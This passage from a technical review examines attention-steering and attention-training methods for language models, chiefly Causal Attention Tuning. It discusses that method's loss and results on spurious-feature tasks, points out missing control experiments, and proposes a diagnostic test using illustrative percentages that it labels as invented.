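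More emphasis on the question wouldn't obviously help with either error. However, the percentages don't show how common neglect was before steering, since steering may already have corrected the errors that neglect caused.

### Training attention towards marked tokens

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, use training to try to prevent misplaced attention. Their method, Causal Attention Tuning, needs training data marked to show which earlier words each important word should depend on. People write a few examples, and an assistant language model, ChatGLM-4-air, follows them to mark the rest of the data. For a problem in which William has 2 bottle caps and buys 41 more, the marks link the answer, 43, to "2 bottle caps" and "41 more".

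The assistant sees the correct answer when it makes the marks, which record what a reader would consider relevant. They are not based on an attribution map or an ablation of the model being trained. In this method, "causal" therefore describes the logic of the problem, not what influences the model.

During training, the method averages the attention weights over all heads and layers. For each position i with marks, Cᵢ is the average weight on the marked tokens and Nᵢ the average on the others. The training penalty is

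attention loss = Σᵢ max(0, m − Cᵢ/Nᵢ)

where m is a chosen threshold. If m is 0.3, the marked tokens average 0.01 and the others 0.05, the ratio is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.1. The method adds this penalty to the usual loss for predicting the next token, and gives it less weight with each pass through the data.

Han and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35 generally worked best. At those values, the penalty disappears well before the marked tokens get as much attention as the others, so it mainly stops their share from becoming very small.

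They tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the correct key tokens. In the easier task, a model reads eight values for a person and predicts whether the risk of cancer is high or low. The risk depends only on smoking, weight and exercise. In the training data, three other values closely track these three. For example, the value for yellow fingers is 1.5 times the value for smoking. The ordinary test set keeps these links, while the shifted test set breaks them, so a model that relies on yellow fingers will make mistakes there. In the harder task, the model reads more values and predicts a number from 0 to 100.

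| Model and task | Training examples | Ordinary test, standard training | Ordinary test, CAT | Shifted test, standard training | Shifted test, CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, easier | 400 | 90.5% | 94.0% | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, easier | 800 | 93.3% | 93.5% | 64.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, easier | 1,600 | 96.0% | 96.8% | 88.3% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harder | 3,000 | 57.8% | 61.4% | 49.6% | 58.5% |
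| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harder | 3,000 | 56.6% | 62.5% | 25.4% | 55.9% |

Across all models and settings, CAT raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on the ordinary tests and 7.6 on the shifted ones. The larger gain on the shifted tests is good evidence that the trained models relied less on misleading values, and this evidence doesn't depend on how anyone interprets an attribution map.

The most striking gain, from 64.5% to 90.5%, may be partly due to chance. Standard training did much better with both 400 and 1,600 examples than with 800, so the 800-example result looks like an unusually bad run. Han and colleagues used a single random seed throughout. They also searched for a good threshold on the easier task, while standard training has no threshold.

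On ordinary mathematics and science questions, where the marks came from the assistant's judgement, the average gain was only 1.6 points. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 65.7% to 66.6% on the school mathematics set GSM8K. After training on GSM8K, its accuracy on a different set, SVAMP, was 69.7% instead of 66.2%.

None of this shows that extra attention to the marked tokens produced the gains. The penalty changes the whole model, which could learn better for some other reason. Han and colleagues could have tested this by training a model with the same number of marks placed on random tokens or on the misleading values. If random marks had raised accuracy on the shifted test as much as the real ones, the benefit would have come from the penalty itself, not the choice of tokens.

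### From a successful repair to a diagnosis

Putting extra weight on a noun may correct an answer even if the model had already given the noun a normal amount, so a successful repair doesn't show that the original weight was at fault. Suppose that the museum model gives "clocks" the same weight in its right and wrong answers, but that one prompt makes the wrong answer "nine" unusually likely. Doubling the influence of "clocks" could still correct the error, even though a lower weight on the noun didn't cause it.

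To test the diagnosis, researchers need to emphasise other tokens to the same degree, and to try the repair on errors where the map showed no neglect. They might get results like these, with invented percentages of errors corrected:

| What the map showed | Extra weight on the key noun | Extra weight on another word |
|---|---|---|
| Noun neglected | 60% | 15% |
| Noun not neglected | 20% | 15% |

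Here, when the map shows neglect, emphasising the noun corrects a percentage of errors 45 percentage points higher than emphasising another word does. When the map doesn't show neglect, the difference is only 5 points. The map would then help predict which errors the repair can correct. If emphasising the noun corrected 60% of the errors in both rows, it would be a good repair, but the map wouldn't help predict which errors it can correct.

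None of the four studies runs this test. ATAR comes closest because it compares emphasis on different parts of the text, but those parts are whole questions and plan steps, which both matter to the answer. The ABO error-correction experiment, the main PASTA experiments and the CAT experiments have no control in which other tokens get the same emphasis. None of the studies sorts its errors by whether an attribution map showed neglect.

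An ABO bias of 1 raises a weight of 0.10 to 0.23, but a weight of 0.01 only to about 0.027. To give the control word and the key noun the same emphasis, researchers should therefore choose a control word whose starting weight is similar to the noun's. They should also apply the same emphasis to prompts that the model answered correctly, since a repair that makes many of those answers wrong may just be making the model less predictable.

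A developer can run a small version of the test on a single error. If extra weight on "clocks" changes the museum answer to "two", and the same increase for "school" or "paintings" doesn't, the choice of noun matters. The developer should then replace "clocks" with "paintings" in the question and emphasise the new word. If the model still answers "two", the emphasis only moved it away from "nine".
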